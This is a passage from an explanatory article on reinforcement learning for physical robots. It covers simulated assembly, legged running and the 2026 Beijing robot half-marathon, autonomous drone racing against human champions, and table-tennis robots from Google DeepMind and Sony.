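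Random movements would practically never thread a nut, so the researchers changed where the practice begins. They stored a large collection of starting states, from loose parts on the table to parts already in the gripper or almost in place. The policy can learn to finish an assembly first and then work from earlier and earlier states. The program picks each state with a probability roughly proportional to

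√(p(1 − p))

where p is the policy's recent success rate from that state. The formula gives 0.5 for a state the policy solves half the time, 0.3 at a success rate of 90% and 0.1 at 99%, so most practice goes to states that are neither hopeless nor easy. Starting Atari games from positions that a human had reached worked on a similar principle, and is just as hard to do outside a simulator.

The shared policy succeeded in 98.2% of attempts, against an average of 81.4% for 20 policies that each trained on one task. The 98.2% figure covers all the starting states, including the nearly finished ones. The single-task policies almost never succeeded with the smallest nut, peg and rod because they couldn't reliably pick them up. The shared policy could pick them up, presumably because it had learned to handle larger parts.

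Extra rewards for reaching and aligning the part raised the single-task success rate on the smallest nut from almost nothing to 45%, which fits Irpan's account of rare rewards. But in the shared policy they cut overall success to 17.8%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the extra rewards favoured different partial solutions for different parts.

In a harder version, separate policies had to assemble several parts in any order and were rewarded only when all the parts were in place. With ten parts, the success rate was 84%, equivalent to about 98.3% per part. One policy fetched a distant USB connector, put it down nearby, fitted a rod and came back for the connector. With single parts, the main policy learned to drop a peg it was holding by the middle and pick it up again near one end, so that the peg could go all the way in.

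Based on the published settings, the main policy trained for about 65 years of simulated time, far less than the 13,000 years OpenAI used for the Rubik's Cube.

*AlphaNIST* has not yet run on a real robot. The simulated arm has the speed and force limits of a real arm, the Franka Panda, and other groups have moved assembly policies from similar simulations to that arm. But the policy gets its data on each part's surface from the simulator, not from a camera, and Zhang and colleagues have not yet tested it with real sensors on the physical board. They also did not compare it with a human assembler, although they took inspiration from AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players. Moving to hardware can take far longer than the simulation work. OpenAI solved the Rubik's Cube in simulation after two months, but needed another 27 months to solve it with the real hand.

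## Running robots: from Spot to the Beijing half-marathon

Zhang and colleagues' assembly policy has not yet been used on a real robot, but walking and running policies have been moving from simulation to real robots since about 2019. Running is in some ways easier than assembly. On flat ground the robot touches only the floor, and the policy can often work without a camera because sensors in the joints and body supply most of the information it needs to balance.

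### Speed, energy and falls

The reward for running can be quite simple. One version gives the robot points at every time step for its forward speed v and subtracts some for the power P that its motors use:

r_t = v_t − cP_t

The constant c sets how much speed the robot must gain to justify the extra energy. A fall ends the attempt, so the policy also loses all the reward it would have collected afterwards.

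That loss doesn't always deter falling. Suppose a steady gait earns 1 point per time step and never falls. With γ at 0.99, its total discounted reward is 100. A second gait earns 5% more per step but has a one-in-a-thousand chance of falling at each step. Its expected total is

1.05 / (1 − 0.99 × 0.999) ≈ 96

so training would favour the steady gait. But if the second gait earned 15% more, it would score about 105 and win, although at 50 steps a second the robot would fall about every 20 seconds. Engineers can prevent this with a separate penalty for falls. A penalty of 100 points would bring the faster gait back down to about 96.

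Robots can fall in a simulator without damage, and thousands can practise there at once. The Beijing Humanoid Robot Innovation Center used more than 10,000 virtual robots to prepare its humanoid Tiangong Ultra. The Center's head of motion control told Wang Haonan (*加速奔跑的,不只是机器人*, 2026) that the virtual robots ran for 27,300 hours in total, over 100,000 iterations. That is about three years of running, but less than three hours for each robot. If an iteration means one update of the policy, each robot ran for only about a tenth of a second between updates. That is less than a stride, so the training presumably relied on a value function to estimate how the rest of the run would go.

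### ANYmal and its motors

The historical example of this approach is ANYmal, a four-legged robot that is about the size of a medium dog and has 12 motorised joints. *Learning agile and dynamic motor skills for legged robots* (2019), by Jemin Hwangbo and colleagues, describes its training. Standard physics describes the robot's rigid parts well, but Hwangbo and colleagues considered it nearly impossible to accurately model the motors' mechanical parts and control software, which turn commands into torque.

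They therefore learned that part of the simulator from the real robot, in four steps:

1. They modelled the body and legs with ordinary physics, allowing for some uncertainty in the values.
2. They recorded commands and torques on the physical robot and trained a network, the "actuator net", to predict one from the other.
3. They put this network into the simulator and trained the running policy there with RL.
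4. They ran the finished policy on the real robot.

The Stanford helicopter group had also used flight data to correct its physics model, but only along a single path. The actuator net has to be accurate for whatever movements the policy produces during training.

According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2019), the policy takes in the body's height and speed, the joints' positions and speeds, a short history of the joints, and its previous action. It outputs a target position for each joint. The joints follow these targets loosely, like soft springs, so a leg can give a little if its foot lands early. Choosing an action takes about 25 microseconds on a single processor thread, far less time than it takes controllers that work out each movement from a model.

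The learned policy beat ANYmal's previous speed record by 25%. This is good evidence for learning, because the same type of robot set the previous record with earlier controllers. The same network with different weights could also get the robot back on its feet after a fall.

### Spot at three times its default speed

In March 2025, the RAI Institute, a robotics research organisation, used policies trained by RL to raise the running speed of Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot Spot from 1.7 to 5.2 metres per second. The institute has given its fullest description of how it narrows the gap between simulation and reality for another robot, a bicycle that can jump and flip. For the bicycle, the institute combined domain randomization with physical tests, such as dropping it to measure how its wheels bounce, and modelled how the battery's voltage affects the motors.

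Spot's lower figure, 1.7, is its default maximum speed, so the learned policy is being compared with an engineered controller, not a person. That speed may be easy to beat, because a manufacturer has good reason to set the default limit well below what the legs can do when customers mostly want a robot that stays upright. Engineers who cared only about speed might have made Spot run faster without any learning, so the threefold gain doesn't measure the benefit of RL alone.

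Spot's top speed of 5.2 metres per second is almost exactly the average speed at which Zhao Haijie won the men's half-marathon in Beijing in April 2026. Zhao, however, maintained that average for more than an hour.

Two-legged robots are harder to balance. Cassie, a pair of legs without an upper body, ran five kilometres outdoors in 2021. Its co-creator Jonathan Hurst told Scientific American that he believes this was the first time a two-legged robot had used RL to control its own running outdoors (*A robot ran a half marathon faster than a human*, 2026).

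### Faster than the half-marathon record

On 19 April 2026, more than 100 teams entered robots in the Beijing E-Town half-marathon. A humanoid called Lightning, from the Chinese smartphone maker Honor, won in 50 minutes and 26 seconds. That time was about 12% shorter than the human world record, which the Ugandan runner Jacob Kiplimo had set in Lisbon the month before.

| Runner | Time | Average speed (m/s) |
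|---|---|---|
| Honor robot, remotely controlled | 48:19 | 7.28 |
| Lightning, autonomous (winner) | 50:26 | 6.97 |
| Kiplimo, human world record | 57:20 | 6.13 |
| Zhao, winner of the 2026 men's race | 1:07:47 | 5.19 |
| Tiangong Ultra, winner of the 2025 robot race | 2:40:42 | 2.19 |

The organisers multiplied the times of remotely controlled robots by 1.2, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Who is Winner?* (2026). This raised the fastest robot's time from 48:19 to 57:59, which is slower than the human record. That robot therefore ranked behind three autonomous ones, also from Honor. The slowest of those three took about 53 minutes, according to the Associated Press' *Humanoid robot wins Beijing half-marathon, defeating the human world record* (2026).

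Most of the field was far less impressive. The Verge Today's *Humanoid robot half marathon record* (2026) reports that 47 of 102 teams finished, including 18 autonomous ones. Organisers said 38% of the entries were autonomous, so slightly under half of both the autonomous and the non-autonomous teams would have finished. In 2025, six of 21 robots finished.

### Batteries, cooling and a crash

People and robots ran in parallel lanes. The robots started 30 seconds apart, each followed by a judge in a golf cart who recorded battery changes, rule violations and penalties. According to Sun's *2026北京亦庄人形机器人半程马拉松将实现人机共跑*, under the rules announced in December 2025, an autonomous robot's result was its net time plus any penalties. Chinese reports describe Lightning's 50:26 as a net time, so it would exclude any penalty.

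Teams could change batteries during the race. One Shanghai company told Wang Haonan that its robot used to need five or six changes in a half-marathon and had to restart after each one. Each change took three or four minutes, for a total of at least 15 minutes. In 2026 a change took ten seconds and the robot stayed on. Wang credits better batteries with shortening net times, which suggests that the clock kept running during changes. Honor adapted battery technology from its phones so that Lightning needed fewer changes, according to Huanqiu's *人形机器人跑步前进* (2026), which doesn't give the number.

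Honor also put liquid cooling inside the motors, with a pump that moves more than four litres a minute. Yanran Ding, a roboticist at the University of Michigan, told Scientific American that motors could already run fast over short distances, but heat was the bottleneck over long ones.

The organisers allowed people to intervene with autonomous robots in only four situations, according to Li's *从能跑能跳到能干活,2026机器人半马释放产业升级信号* (2026). A fall evidently didn't disqualify a robot. Smithsonian magazine's *A Humanoid Robot Just Beat the Human World Record* (2026) reports that Lightning hit a barricade and fell in the final stretch, and that people helped it up. It then finished and kept the title.

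### Which parts were learned?

Each robot in the Beijing race had to stay upright while moving its legs and find its way along the course. "Autonomous" referred only to finding the way. The remotely controlled robots must have balanced themselves too, because a person steering by remote control can't also balance a robot by hand at seven metres per second.

Navigation may not have involved any RL. The teams had the course mapped in advance, and New Atlas' *Robot smashes human record in half-marathon* (2026) reports that the autonomous robots received guidance from China's BeiDou satellites and a 5G network. According to iRunFar's *2026 Beijing E-Town Half Marathon Humanoid Robot Beats Human World Record* (2026), Lightning appears to have carried a lidar (a laser scanner that measures distances) where a head would be.

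Honor appears not to have published how it developed Lightning's gait, so RL's role in the record is unclear. CCTV's *China-Robot Half-Marathon/Engineering* (2026) says Honor used artificial intelligence to design the robot's body, with software that could work through nearly 30,000 designs in three months. An Honor engineer told Huanqiu that a "dynamic balance algorithm" had once let the robot recover from a collision, which could describe a learned policy or a conventional controller. Honor has also advertised for RL engineers to work on humanoids. Scientific American judged that the simulation training behind Cassie "likely" underlies robots like Lightning too, a reasonable guess given how common the method has become.

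The experts Scientific American interviewed gave most of the credit for the year's progress to hardware. Alan Fern, who worked on Cassie with Hurst, saw no scientific advance in how the robots walked and attributed the improvement to "good old-fashioned engineering and investment". Ding pointed to Lightning's very large hip and knee motors, light shins and small arms. A light foot wastes less energy each time it hits the ground. Ren Teng, a control engineer on the Tiangong team, told Huanqiu that both better motors and better control algorithms were responsible.

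Some evidence supports Ren. Many teams entered the same model of robot with their own software, and Wang found that their results varied enormously. These differences can't come from the motors, but they may come from navigation, pacing or battery changes, so they don't show how much a better-trained gait helped.

### Legs and wheels

The result is interesting only because the robot ran on legs and had to recover its balance at every stride for 21 kilometres. A car would have finished the course in well under half an hour, and nobody would have compared it with Kiplimo. Rodney Brooks made much the same point to Scientific American when he likened the event to old races between horses and cars.

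The human record is a somewhat arbitrary mark for that achievement, because the robot changed batteries and pumped coolant through its joints, while Kiplimo relied on his own body. The previous year's winning robot time is a better measure of progress in robotics, and Lightning was more than three times as fast. Even that gain reflects new motors, cooling and batteries as well as new software.

Brooks objected mainly that Lightning could not have run safely among people. Fern was milder and compared its autonomy to that of a car that stays in its lane. He would have found it scientifically interesting if a robot had been put in an unfamiliar place and had to get through a crowded market without hitting anyone. No robot in Beijing attempted that, and barriers along the course separated the human runners from the robots.

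### Sprints at the World Humanoid Robot Games

Over 100 metres, batteries and heat matter much less. A few months before the August 2026 Games, the Chinese company Unitree ran its H1 humanoid at a peak of 10 metres per second after removing its head and hands. Wang Songsong (2026), in *Unitree's H1 robot runs 10 meters per second*, compared this with Usain Bolt's 10.44, but that is Bolt's average over 100 metres, including the start. In a test before the Games, Lightning reached a peak of 14.5 metres per second and finished in 9.32 seconds, according to Reuters' *Chinese humanoid robot Lightning beats human 100m world record, state media says* (2026). Its average was about 10.7 metres per second, only slightly above Bolt's.

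After running 9.39 seconds on the opening day, Tiangong Ultra ran 8.86 in a later round and won the final on 26 August in 8.64, according to Global Times' *Tiangong Ultra resets 100m mark at 8.64s* (2026). The robot improved by three-quarters of a second in only four days, so the gain probably didn't come from a new body. The team may have retrained the policy or let the robot run closer to its limits.

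Tiangong Ultra also won the 400 metres in 38.15 seconds, against a human record of 43.03. The winning robots' times were 10% below the human record at 100 metres, 11% at 400 metres and 12% in the half-marathon. The remotely controlled robot that ran the half-marathon faster than the winner was 16% below the record. The gap grew only slightly with distance because the robots slowed down almost as much as people do. Motors don't tire, so the cause was presumably heat and limited battery power.

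The other three finalists in the 400 metres all used Honor's Lightning. According to Global Times' *Tien Kung Ultra robot wins 1st gold medal* (2026), they finished in 39.45, 39.66 and 40.08 seconds, much closer together than the half-marathon teams that used identical robots. Over such a short distance, the robot may matter more than the team's own software, or all three teams may have run the same controller from Honor.

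## Drone racing against human champions

Drone racing allows a cleaner comparison than the running races, because a person and a computer can fly the same aircraft. In first-person-view racing, each pilot wears a headset showing live video from the drone's camera and steers the drone by remote control through a series of gates. The fastest drones exceed 100 kilometres per hour.

Until recently, autonomous drones were much slower than good pilots. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) reports that the top speed at the first autonomous drone race, in 2016, was 0.6 metres per second, slower than a walk. In 2019, the two best teams in a contest with a million-dollar prize still took almost twice as long as a professional pilot. Some later systems reached expert speed, but they relied on motion capture, in which cameras around the hall measure the drone's position. In *Champion-level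 drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023) considered this unfair to the pilots, who have only the video from the drone. Their system, Swift, raced three champions in 2022 using only onboard sensors and computers.

### How Swift flies

Swift first estimates where it is, then passes the estimate to a learned policy. A tracking camera and a motion sensor provide an estimate of the drone's movement 100 times a second. Small errors in this estimate add up, especially when the images blur at racing speed. A neural network finds the corners of the gates in the images, and Swift uses a map of the track to calculate its position from where the corners appear. A Kalman filter, a standard method for combining uncertain measurements, uses these positions to correct the accumulated error.

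Swift's policy takes 31 numbers as input and, unlike the PR2's network, no images. The numbers give the drone's position, velocity and orientation, the positions of the next gate's four corners relative to the drone, and the previous command. The network has just two layers of 128 units. It outputs the total thrust and three rates of rotation, the same commands a human pilot gives. Ordinary flight-control software converts these into motor commands.

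The reward at each time step is

r_t = λ₁(d_{t−1} − d_t) + λ₂ exp(λ₃δ⁴) + s_t − c_t

Here d is the distance to the centre of the next gate, so the first term rewards progress. δ is the angle between the camera's direction and the gate, and the second term is largest when the gate is centred in the picture. The term s_t favours smooth commands, and c_t is a penalty of 5 for a crash, which also ends the flight. The λ values set the balance between the terms.

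The progress rewards add up to the same total on any route to a gate, fast or slow. A faster drone still gets more reward because it passes more gates in a simulated flight, which lasts at most 1,500 steps. Discounting also makes early progress worth more. Keeping the gate in view makes the position estimate more accurate, though it doesn't by itself make the drone faster.

Training used 100 simulated drones at once and took 50 minutes on a single workstation.

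### Fifty seconds of real flight

The simulated drone responded to commands slightly differently from the real one, and its position estimates were too good. OpenAI had dealt with such differences by randomizing the simulator. Kaufmann and colleagues did not randomize the drone's physics. They measured the simulator's errors instead:

1. An early policy flew the real track three times, using motion capture to know its position. This produced about 50 seconds of data.
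2. The researchers compared Swift's onboard position estimates with the motion-capture measurements, and the simulated accelerations with the real ones.
3. They added both kinds of error to the simulator. The position errors varied randomly, so a statistical model generated new, realistic ones during training. The errors in the physics were largely repeatable, so the simulator estimated them from the five most similar moments in the recorded flights.
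4. The policy then trained for another 20 million steps in the corrected simulator.

ANYmal's actuator net had also used real measurements to improve a simulator, but Swift's correction covered the sensors as well as the physics.

In simulated tests with more realistic physics or sensing, three alternatives failed to complete a single lap: a policy without the correction, a policy trained with domain randomization, and a conventional controller that followed a precomputed path. Kaufmann and colleagues acknowledged that the comparison wasn't entirely fair, because only Swift had learned from real flights. When they gave the alternatives Swift's model of the position errors, all three improved, but only Swift completed the track reliably.

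The races used no motion capture, but the preparation on the same track did. Kaufmann and colleagues compare this preparation to the pilots' week of practice.

### Fifteen wins in 25 races

Swift's opponents were Alex Vanover, the 2019 Drone Racing League world champion; Thomas Bitmatta, two-time winner of the MultiGP International Open World Cup; and Marvin Schaepper, three-time Swiss champion. Their drones had the same weight, shape and propulsion as Swift, carrying ballast in place of its computer and tracking camera. Each race was three laps of a 75-metre track with seven gates.

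Swift won five of nine races against Vanover, four of seven against Bitmatta and six of nine against Schaepper. Fifteen wins in 25 races would not be very surprising between equals, since a fair coin lands heads at least 15 times in 25 tosses about one time in five. The times are stronger evidence. Swift's best race was half a second faster than the best human race, flown by Vanover, and over hundreds of laps its times were lower on average and varied less. The averages somewhat overstate Swift's advantage, because the pilots sometimes chose to fly more slowly, while Swift always flew as fast as it could.

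Swift was slower than its opponent in only two of its ten losses. It hit a gate in four others and collided with the opponent's drone in the remaining four. The policy received no information about the other drone, so it could not steer around its opponent or slow down when it had a safe lead. The human pilots could also keep racing after a crash if their drone still flew, but Swift had not learned to do this.

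### What a faster reaction is worth

Because the drones have identical motors, the main advantages apart from learning are in sensing and reaction time. Swift takes about 40 milliseconds to turn a sensor reading into a command, while expert pilots take about 220 on average. At 20 metres per second, a drone travels 0.8 metres in 40 milliseconds and 4.4 metres in 220. A pilot who knows the track can start a turn early because the gates stay in place, unlike the ball in table tennis, but will be late in correcting anything unexpected.

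Swift's motion sensor also gave it information that the pilots lacked, because a person on the ground can't feel the drone accelerate. The pilots had better video, with 120 images a second compared with Swift's 30.

On average, Swift took off 120 milliseconds before the pilots. If the race clock started at the start signal, that would account for about a quarter of its half-second lead. Swift also gained time in tight turns, particularly in the split-S, where the drone flies through one gate and then dives in a half-loop through another directly below it. The pilots were faster at the beginning and end of this manoeuvre but slower overall.

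Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that pilots plan only about one gate ahead, while a value function lets the policy account for rewards further in the future. That would be an advantage of learning, but quick reactions also make it safer to fly a tight line, and the races don't show how much each contributed.

### MonoRace in Abu Dhabi

Swift's developers had organised its races themselves. In April 2025, the Abu Dhabi Autonomous Racing League (A2RL) and the Drone Champions League staged an independent contest. They supplied the drones, each with a single forward-facing camera and a motion sensor, and banned motion capture and precise measurement of the track. A team from Delft University of Technology won with a system called MonoRace.

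Like Swift, MonoRace locates itself by finding gate corners in the camera image and combining them with motion-sensor data. In violent turns, the accelerometer reached its limit of 16 times the acceleration of gravity, and its false readings caused several crashes. The team had the software detect these moments and use predictions from a model of the drone instead. The camera sat on a flexible mount, so its angle changed with every knock. After a crash, the team flew a lap with a cautious policy, then adjusted the assumed angle until the predicted gate positions matched the images.

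MonoRace's policy has three layers of 64 units and commands the four motors directly, 500 times a second, whereas conventional flight software controlled Swift's motors. MonoRace's policy can change a motor command from zero to full power in two milliseconds. Without motion capture, the team could not measure the simulator's errors as Swift's developers had, so they used domain randomization, typically varying the simulated drone's physical properties by 40% or 50%. Guido de Croon, who supervised the team, told the European Space Agency that switching from behaviour cloning to RL had made such networks significantly more efficient and robust.

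The team trained several policies with different trade-offs between speed and safety. A cautious one that needed about 23 seconds for the two laps succeeded in 88% of its 43 flights. The fastest took 16.56 seconds and reached about 100 kilometres per hour. The organisers' own timing, which differs slightly, gives these results for MonoRace's three knockout heats against pilots whom Bahnam and colleagues describe as world champions:

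| Round | MonoRace | Human opponent | Opponent's times in other heats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter-final | 17.18 s | Vicent, no time | None listed |
| Semi-final | 16.59 s | Killian, no time | 24.07 s and 19.71 s |
| Final | No time | Yuki, no time | 23.06 s and 20.74 s |

A missing time presumably means that the drone didn't finish. If so, MonoRace won two heats by completing the course when its opponent did not. Neither drone finished the final, so the one that got further presumably won, as in Swift's races. MonoRace beat three champions in a knockout tournament, but never in a heat that both drones finished. Three heats are also a small sample, since an evenly matched competitor would win three in a row one time in eight.

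The claim that MonoRace was faster depends on the other heats. Its time of 16.59 seconds was 16% shorter than Killian's best listed time and 20% shorter than Yuki's. The clock started only when a drone passed the first gate, so a quick reaction to the starting signal doesn't explain the gap. But Killian and Yuki may have flown those heats cautiously, since finishing was enough to win if the opponent crashed.

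MonoRace's speed may also have caused some of the human crashes. Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, raced a newer Zurich drone against Schaepper, by then a five-time Swiss champion. Schaepper completed all ten runs alone on the track, but in five races against the drone covered only 53% of the distance on average, usually because of increasingly risky attempts to catch up. If the same happened in Abu Dhabi, MonoRace's speed partly explains the missing times.

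*Science Robotics* published the MonoRace study in October 2026, and Popular Science covered it under the headline "An AI-racing drone beat the best humans and set a world record" (DeGeurin, 2026). By then, one of the world's best pilots had beaten an autonomous drone in the same league.

### Minchan Kim's win

A2RL held its second championship on 21 and 22 January 2026, according to City AM's *A2RL Drone Championship Sets the Pace for AI in Autonomous Flight* (2026). In the human-versus-machine final, the South Korean world champion Minchan Kim faced a drone from TII Racing, the team of Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute. The best-of-nine match was tied at four wins each when the drone clipped a gate in the last heat and could not recover.

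Kim often let the drone take an early lead and flew clean lines while waiting for it to crash, according to Khaleej Times' *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi*. Aaesha Al Shehhi, a researcher on the TII team, said the difference was that Kim could recover from a crash. Swift had also been unable to recover from crashes more than three years earlier.

The TII drone won the speed contest for autonomous drones in 12.032 seconds, ahead of the Delft team's 12.832, according to Bernama's *A2RL Drone Championship Pits Human Skill Against AI*. Bernama calls these lap times, but they are probably totals for two laps. Klimont (2026) explains in *A2RL Season2* that speed runs consisted of two laps, and Klimont's own lower-ranked team completed single laps in about eight seconds.

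It is unclear whether TII's drone used RL in that final. The team's published system, described in *On Your Own* (Bosello, Pinzarrone and colleagues, 2025), did not use RL for control. It calculated the fastest path in advance and followed it with model predictive control (MPC), which repeatedly replans the next moments of flight using a physics model, as the Stanford helicopter did. But that system used a stereo camera, and the 2026 rules allowed only a single-lens one, so TII must have changed the camera and may have changed the controller too. Kim's win is therefore not clear evidence for or against learned control.

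Kim had already raced the 2025 version. On a track where TII had developed the system, the drone averaged 4.65 seconds per lap with onboard sensing, against 4.71 for Kim, but Kim's best lap was much faster, at 3.84 seconds against 4.40. Two other professionals were much slower than the drone, averaging 6.51 and 7.71 seconds. On another track, without motion capture, Kim was faster on average too, at 5.80 seconds against 6.02.

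### Does a racing drone need reinforcement learning?

The 2025 TII results show that a conventional controller can come close to a world champion. *Race to Recovery* (2026), a paper on autonomous driving, still calls RL the strongest demonstrated approach to controlling vehicles at their physical limits. In *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing* (2023), Song, Romero and colleagues compared three controllers to investigate why RL might have an advantage.

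Trajectory tracking calculates a path that specifies where the drone should be at every moment, then uses model predictive control (MPC) to follow it. Contouring control also follows a path but can adjust the timing, so it balances making progress along the path with staying close to it. The RL policy has no path to follow and is rewarded for progress towards the next gate. The table gives average lap times and success rates.

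| Test | Trajectory tracking | Contouring control | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator with simple physics | 4.92 s, 44% | 5.03 s, 76% | 5.14 s, 100% |
| Simulator with realistic physics | 0% | 5.34 s, 20% | 5.26 s, 100% |
| Real drone | 0% | 5.54 s, 50% | 5.35 s, 85% |

All three methods had used a simple physics model for planning or training. Reinforcement learning was the slowest under that model's physics, but the fastest and most reliable when the physics differed from it. The theoretically fastest path uses full motor power throughout, so the drone has no spare power to correct even a small deviation.

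The conventional controllers could fly reliably at somewhat lower speeds. In earlier work on the real drone, trajectory tracking averaged 6.12 seconds and contouring control 5.8. RL's 5.35 seconds is about 8% faster than contouring control. This difference is a more realistic measure of RL's advantage than the success rates in the table. Romero also led the earlier work on contouring control, so that method probably wasn't neglected in the comparison.

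Song and colleagues then tested two explanations. They first gave RL the same objective as MPC, staying close to the precomputed path. RL followed the path less accurately than MPC, so it was not better at optimising a given objective, and both failed with realistic physics. Next, they trained two RL policies without domain randomization, changing only the reward. With realistic physics, the policy rewarded for following the path failed, while the one rewarded for progress passed every gate.

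The learned policy had the advantage because it could optimise a better objective. If a gust pushes a drone off its path, a path-following controller steers back to it, even when a different line through the gate would now be faster. A policy rewarded for progress can take the faster line. The Stanford helicopter's policy could not do this because it was rewarded for following a path.

The Zurich group also raced an RL policy against Vanover, Bitmatta and Schaepper in time trials, and the policy beat all three after only ten minutes of training. However, it used motion capture and reacted faster than the pilots. It also flew closer to the edges of the gates, which Song and colleagues attribute partly to the very accurate position data.

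The January 2026 championship, which Klimont describes, provides a less controlled comparison of MPC and RL. The student team FlyBy, from TU Wien and a robotics club, used MPC throughout qualification, with a best lap of 9.4 seconds. With days to go, the team had trouble getting the controller to follow faster paths and switched to RL. Its best lap on the same drone fell to 7.8 seconds. The learned policy was also stable in parts of the track where MPC had performed poorly. But more time might have improved the MPC controller. A rival team from the Korean university KAIST had recorded faster laps than FlyBy with MPC, but crashed often.

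The gap was larger at the 2025 championship. *Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing* (2025) describes a planning-based system that reached 43 kilometres per hour in the time trial, less than half MonoRace's top speed. The two teams' vision systems also differed, so the difference in controllers may not explain the whole gap.

### Racing in traffic

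Swift and MonoRace flew as if alone on the track. MonoRace finished third in a four-drone race after hitting a slower drone it was lapping. Geles and colleagues therefore trained a policy to race among others. It receives the relative positions and velocities of the other drones, and the simulator includes the turbulent air below their propellers. During training, the policy raced varied opponents, including earlier versions of itself and policies trained to fly alone.

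When four copies of a policy trained to fly alone raced each other in simulation, they had an 85% chance of colliding at the first gate. Policies from the new training had half as many collisions as those trained alone, and their average lap was only 0.03 seconds slower, at 4.96 seconds. The drones learned to block opponents and to hold back when overtaking was unsafe, although nobody had programmed either behaviour.

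On the real track, the new policy beat Schaepper in all five one-on-one races. In four races against three autonomous drones, Schaepper never won and finished second only once, after two of the drones had collided with each other. Schaepper's drone and the autonomous drones had identical hardware, but the policy got its position from motion capture. A drone with only a camera would first have to detect its opponents and estimate their speed.

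### SkyDreamer and the return to pixels

Swift and MonoRace separate vision from control, and both depend on engineers' methods for finding gate corners and calculating positions. *SkyDreamer* (Verraest, Bahnam and colleagues, 2025) returned to an approach closer to the PR2's end-to-end training. A separate network still converts the camera image into a black-and-white picture of 64 by 64 pixels that shows where the gates are. SkyDreamer combines this picture with the drone's rotation rates and motor speeds, and a map of the gates, and outputs commands for the four motors 90 times a second.

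SkyDreamer learns a world model, a network that predicts what will happen after each action. In the simulator, where the drone's true position is available, the world model also learns to estimate it from images and sensor readings. The policy then practises inside the model's predictions, in sequences of 16 steps, or about 0.18 seconds. This saves a lot of computation because the simulator doesn't have to draw an image for every practice step. After training, engineers can read the model's position estimate, which helps them find the cause of a crash.

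Although the reward contains no term for keeping the gates in view, the policy learned to point the camera at them, presumably because it flew worse when it lost sight of them. It also learned to switch the motors rapidly between zero and full power. This worked in simulation but could burn out real motors, so Verraest and colleagues added a penalty for abrupt changes.

SkyDreamer reached 21 metres per second and accelerations of six times gravity on the type of drone used in the 2025 championship. Verraest and colleagues rate SkyDreamer as "likely" champion-level because of those accelerations, which are weaker evidence than a race against pilots. They also note that human pilots can adapt to new tracks and drones with very little training.

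## Table tennis against elite players

*Achieving Human Level Competitive Robot Table Tennis* (D'Ambrosio, Abeyruwan and colleagues, 2024) contrasts table tennis with the races flown by the drone Swift, which it describes as head-to-head time trials. Swift's gates stay in place, but a table tennis opponent chooses every shot and will keep choosing the ones the player returns badly.

Spin adds a second difficulty. Topspin pulls the ball down in flight and makes it shoot forward off the table. Underspin keeps the ball in the air for longer, but after the bounce the ball stays low and tends to drop off the racket into the net. A robot that misjudges the spin will hold its racket at the wrong angle, even if it reaches the ball in time.

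### Google DeepMind's amateur

D'Ambrosio and colleagues at Google DeepMind built what they call the first learned robot to reach amateur human level in competitive table tennis. It was a commercial arm with six joints, mounted on two sliding tracks. Two cameras followed the ball, and a motion-capture system followed the opponent's paddle.

The robot had 17 skills, such as a forehand aimed to the left or a backhand return of an underspin serve. Each was a small network with about 10,000 weights. Whenever the opponent hit the ball, a controller picked one skill. In a rally, it looked up how well each skill had returned similar balls, made a shortlist using five hand-written rules, and favoured skills that had worked against this opponent. The group trained the skills in simulation with an evolutionary method, because standard RL algorithms produced jerkier movements.

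The simulator also had to produce the kinds of shots that people play. The group started with 40 minutes of play between humans and estimated the position, speed and spin of every ball. After training on these estimates, the robot played against people, and the group added the new shots to the data and trained it again. Seven rounds, with more than 50 opponents over three months, produced about 14,000 rally shots. Each round revealed weaknesses and supplied the data to correct them, and the robot was still improving when the group stopped.

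In the final test, the robot played 29 people it had not played against before and won 13 matches. A professional coach, who was also a co-author of the paper, had graded the players.

| Opponents | Matches won by the robot | Points won by the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 100% | 72% |
| Intermediate | 55% | 50% |
| Advanced and above | 0% | 34% |

The rules helped the robot. It could not serve, so the human always served, and neither side could score until the robot had returned the serve. The referee also had a point replayed if the safety system stopped the robot or the ball flew too high for the cameras. In a smaller study where the five human players could score on their serves, the robot beat only one of them, a beginner.

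The robot's main weakness was underspin. It returned about half of the balls with some underspin and almost none of those with a lot. Its software kept the paddle away from the table to prevent collisions, so the paddle could not get under low balls. In tests before the study, the robot's spin detector had recognised only 40% of underspin serves. Players who mentioned underspin in their comments were significantly more likely to have won.

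### Twelve sensors and eight joints

Sony AI, a research division of Sony, started work on its robot, Ace, in 2020. According to Sony AI's announcement (2026), nine cameras locate the ball, and three other sensors measure its spin up to 700 times a second from the movement of the logo printed on it. These sensors are very fast because they register only changes in brightness, and they follow the ball using moving mirrors and telephoto lenses.

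Ace's arm has eight joints, two sliding and six rotating. Peter Dürr, who leads the project, told Dunham (2026) of Reuters that eight was the minimum for competitive shots: three for the racket's position, two for its angle, and three for the speed and strength of the shot. DeepMind's robot also had eight, counting its tracks, but Sony built its own arm with light, stiff parts for fast and repeated impacts. Sony AI's *Inside Project Ace* (2026) gives the delay from sensing to movement as 20.2 milliseconds, against about 100 for DeepMind's robot and 230 for elite players.

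### How Ace learned to play

Ace learned its strokes entirely in simulation with deep RL. Sony AI's *Outplaying Elite Table Tennis Players* explains that the simulated practice started from moments in recorded human play. The recordings determined which balls came towards Ace, but not how it should hit them, so no demonstrator's technique limited what it could learn.

During training, the value function had perfect information about the simulated ball, while the policy received only the kind of sensor readings it would get in a match. The policy gradually learned to combine these readings and anticipate the ball's path. Ace's policy learned only from the value function's ratings of its actions, whereas the PR2's network had to copy a better-informed teacher. Dürr had not expected the method to work on a physical robot.

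A separate part of the system chooses the type of shot, and the policy carries it out. The 2026 version has nine types, which combine three directions (left, middle and right) with backspin, topspin or a free choice of spin. The system picks among them partly at random to make its shots harder to predict.

Ace's serves came from a genetic algorithm, a form of evolutionary search, rather than from RL. Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) says that the algorithm looked in simulation for serves with high speed and spin. The team then tried these on the real robot and dropped the ones that failed.

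### Games and matches in 2025

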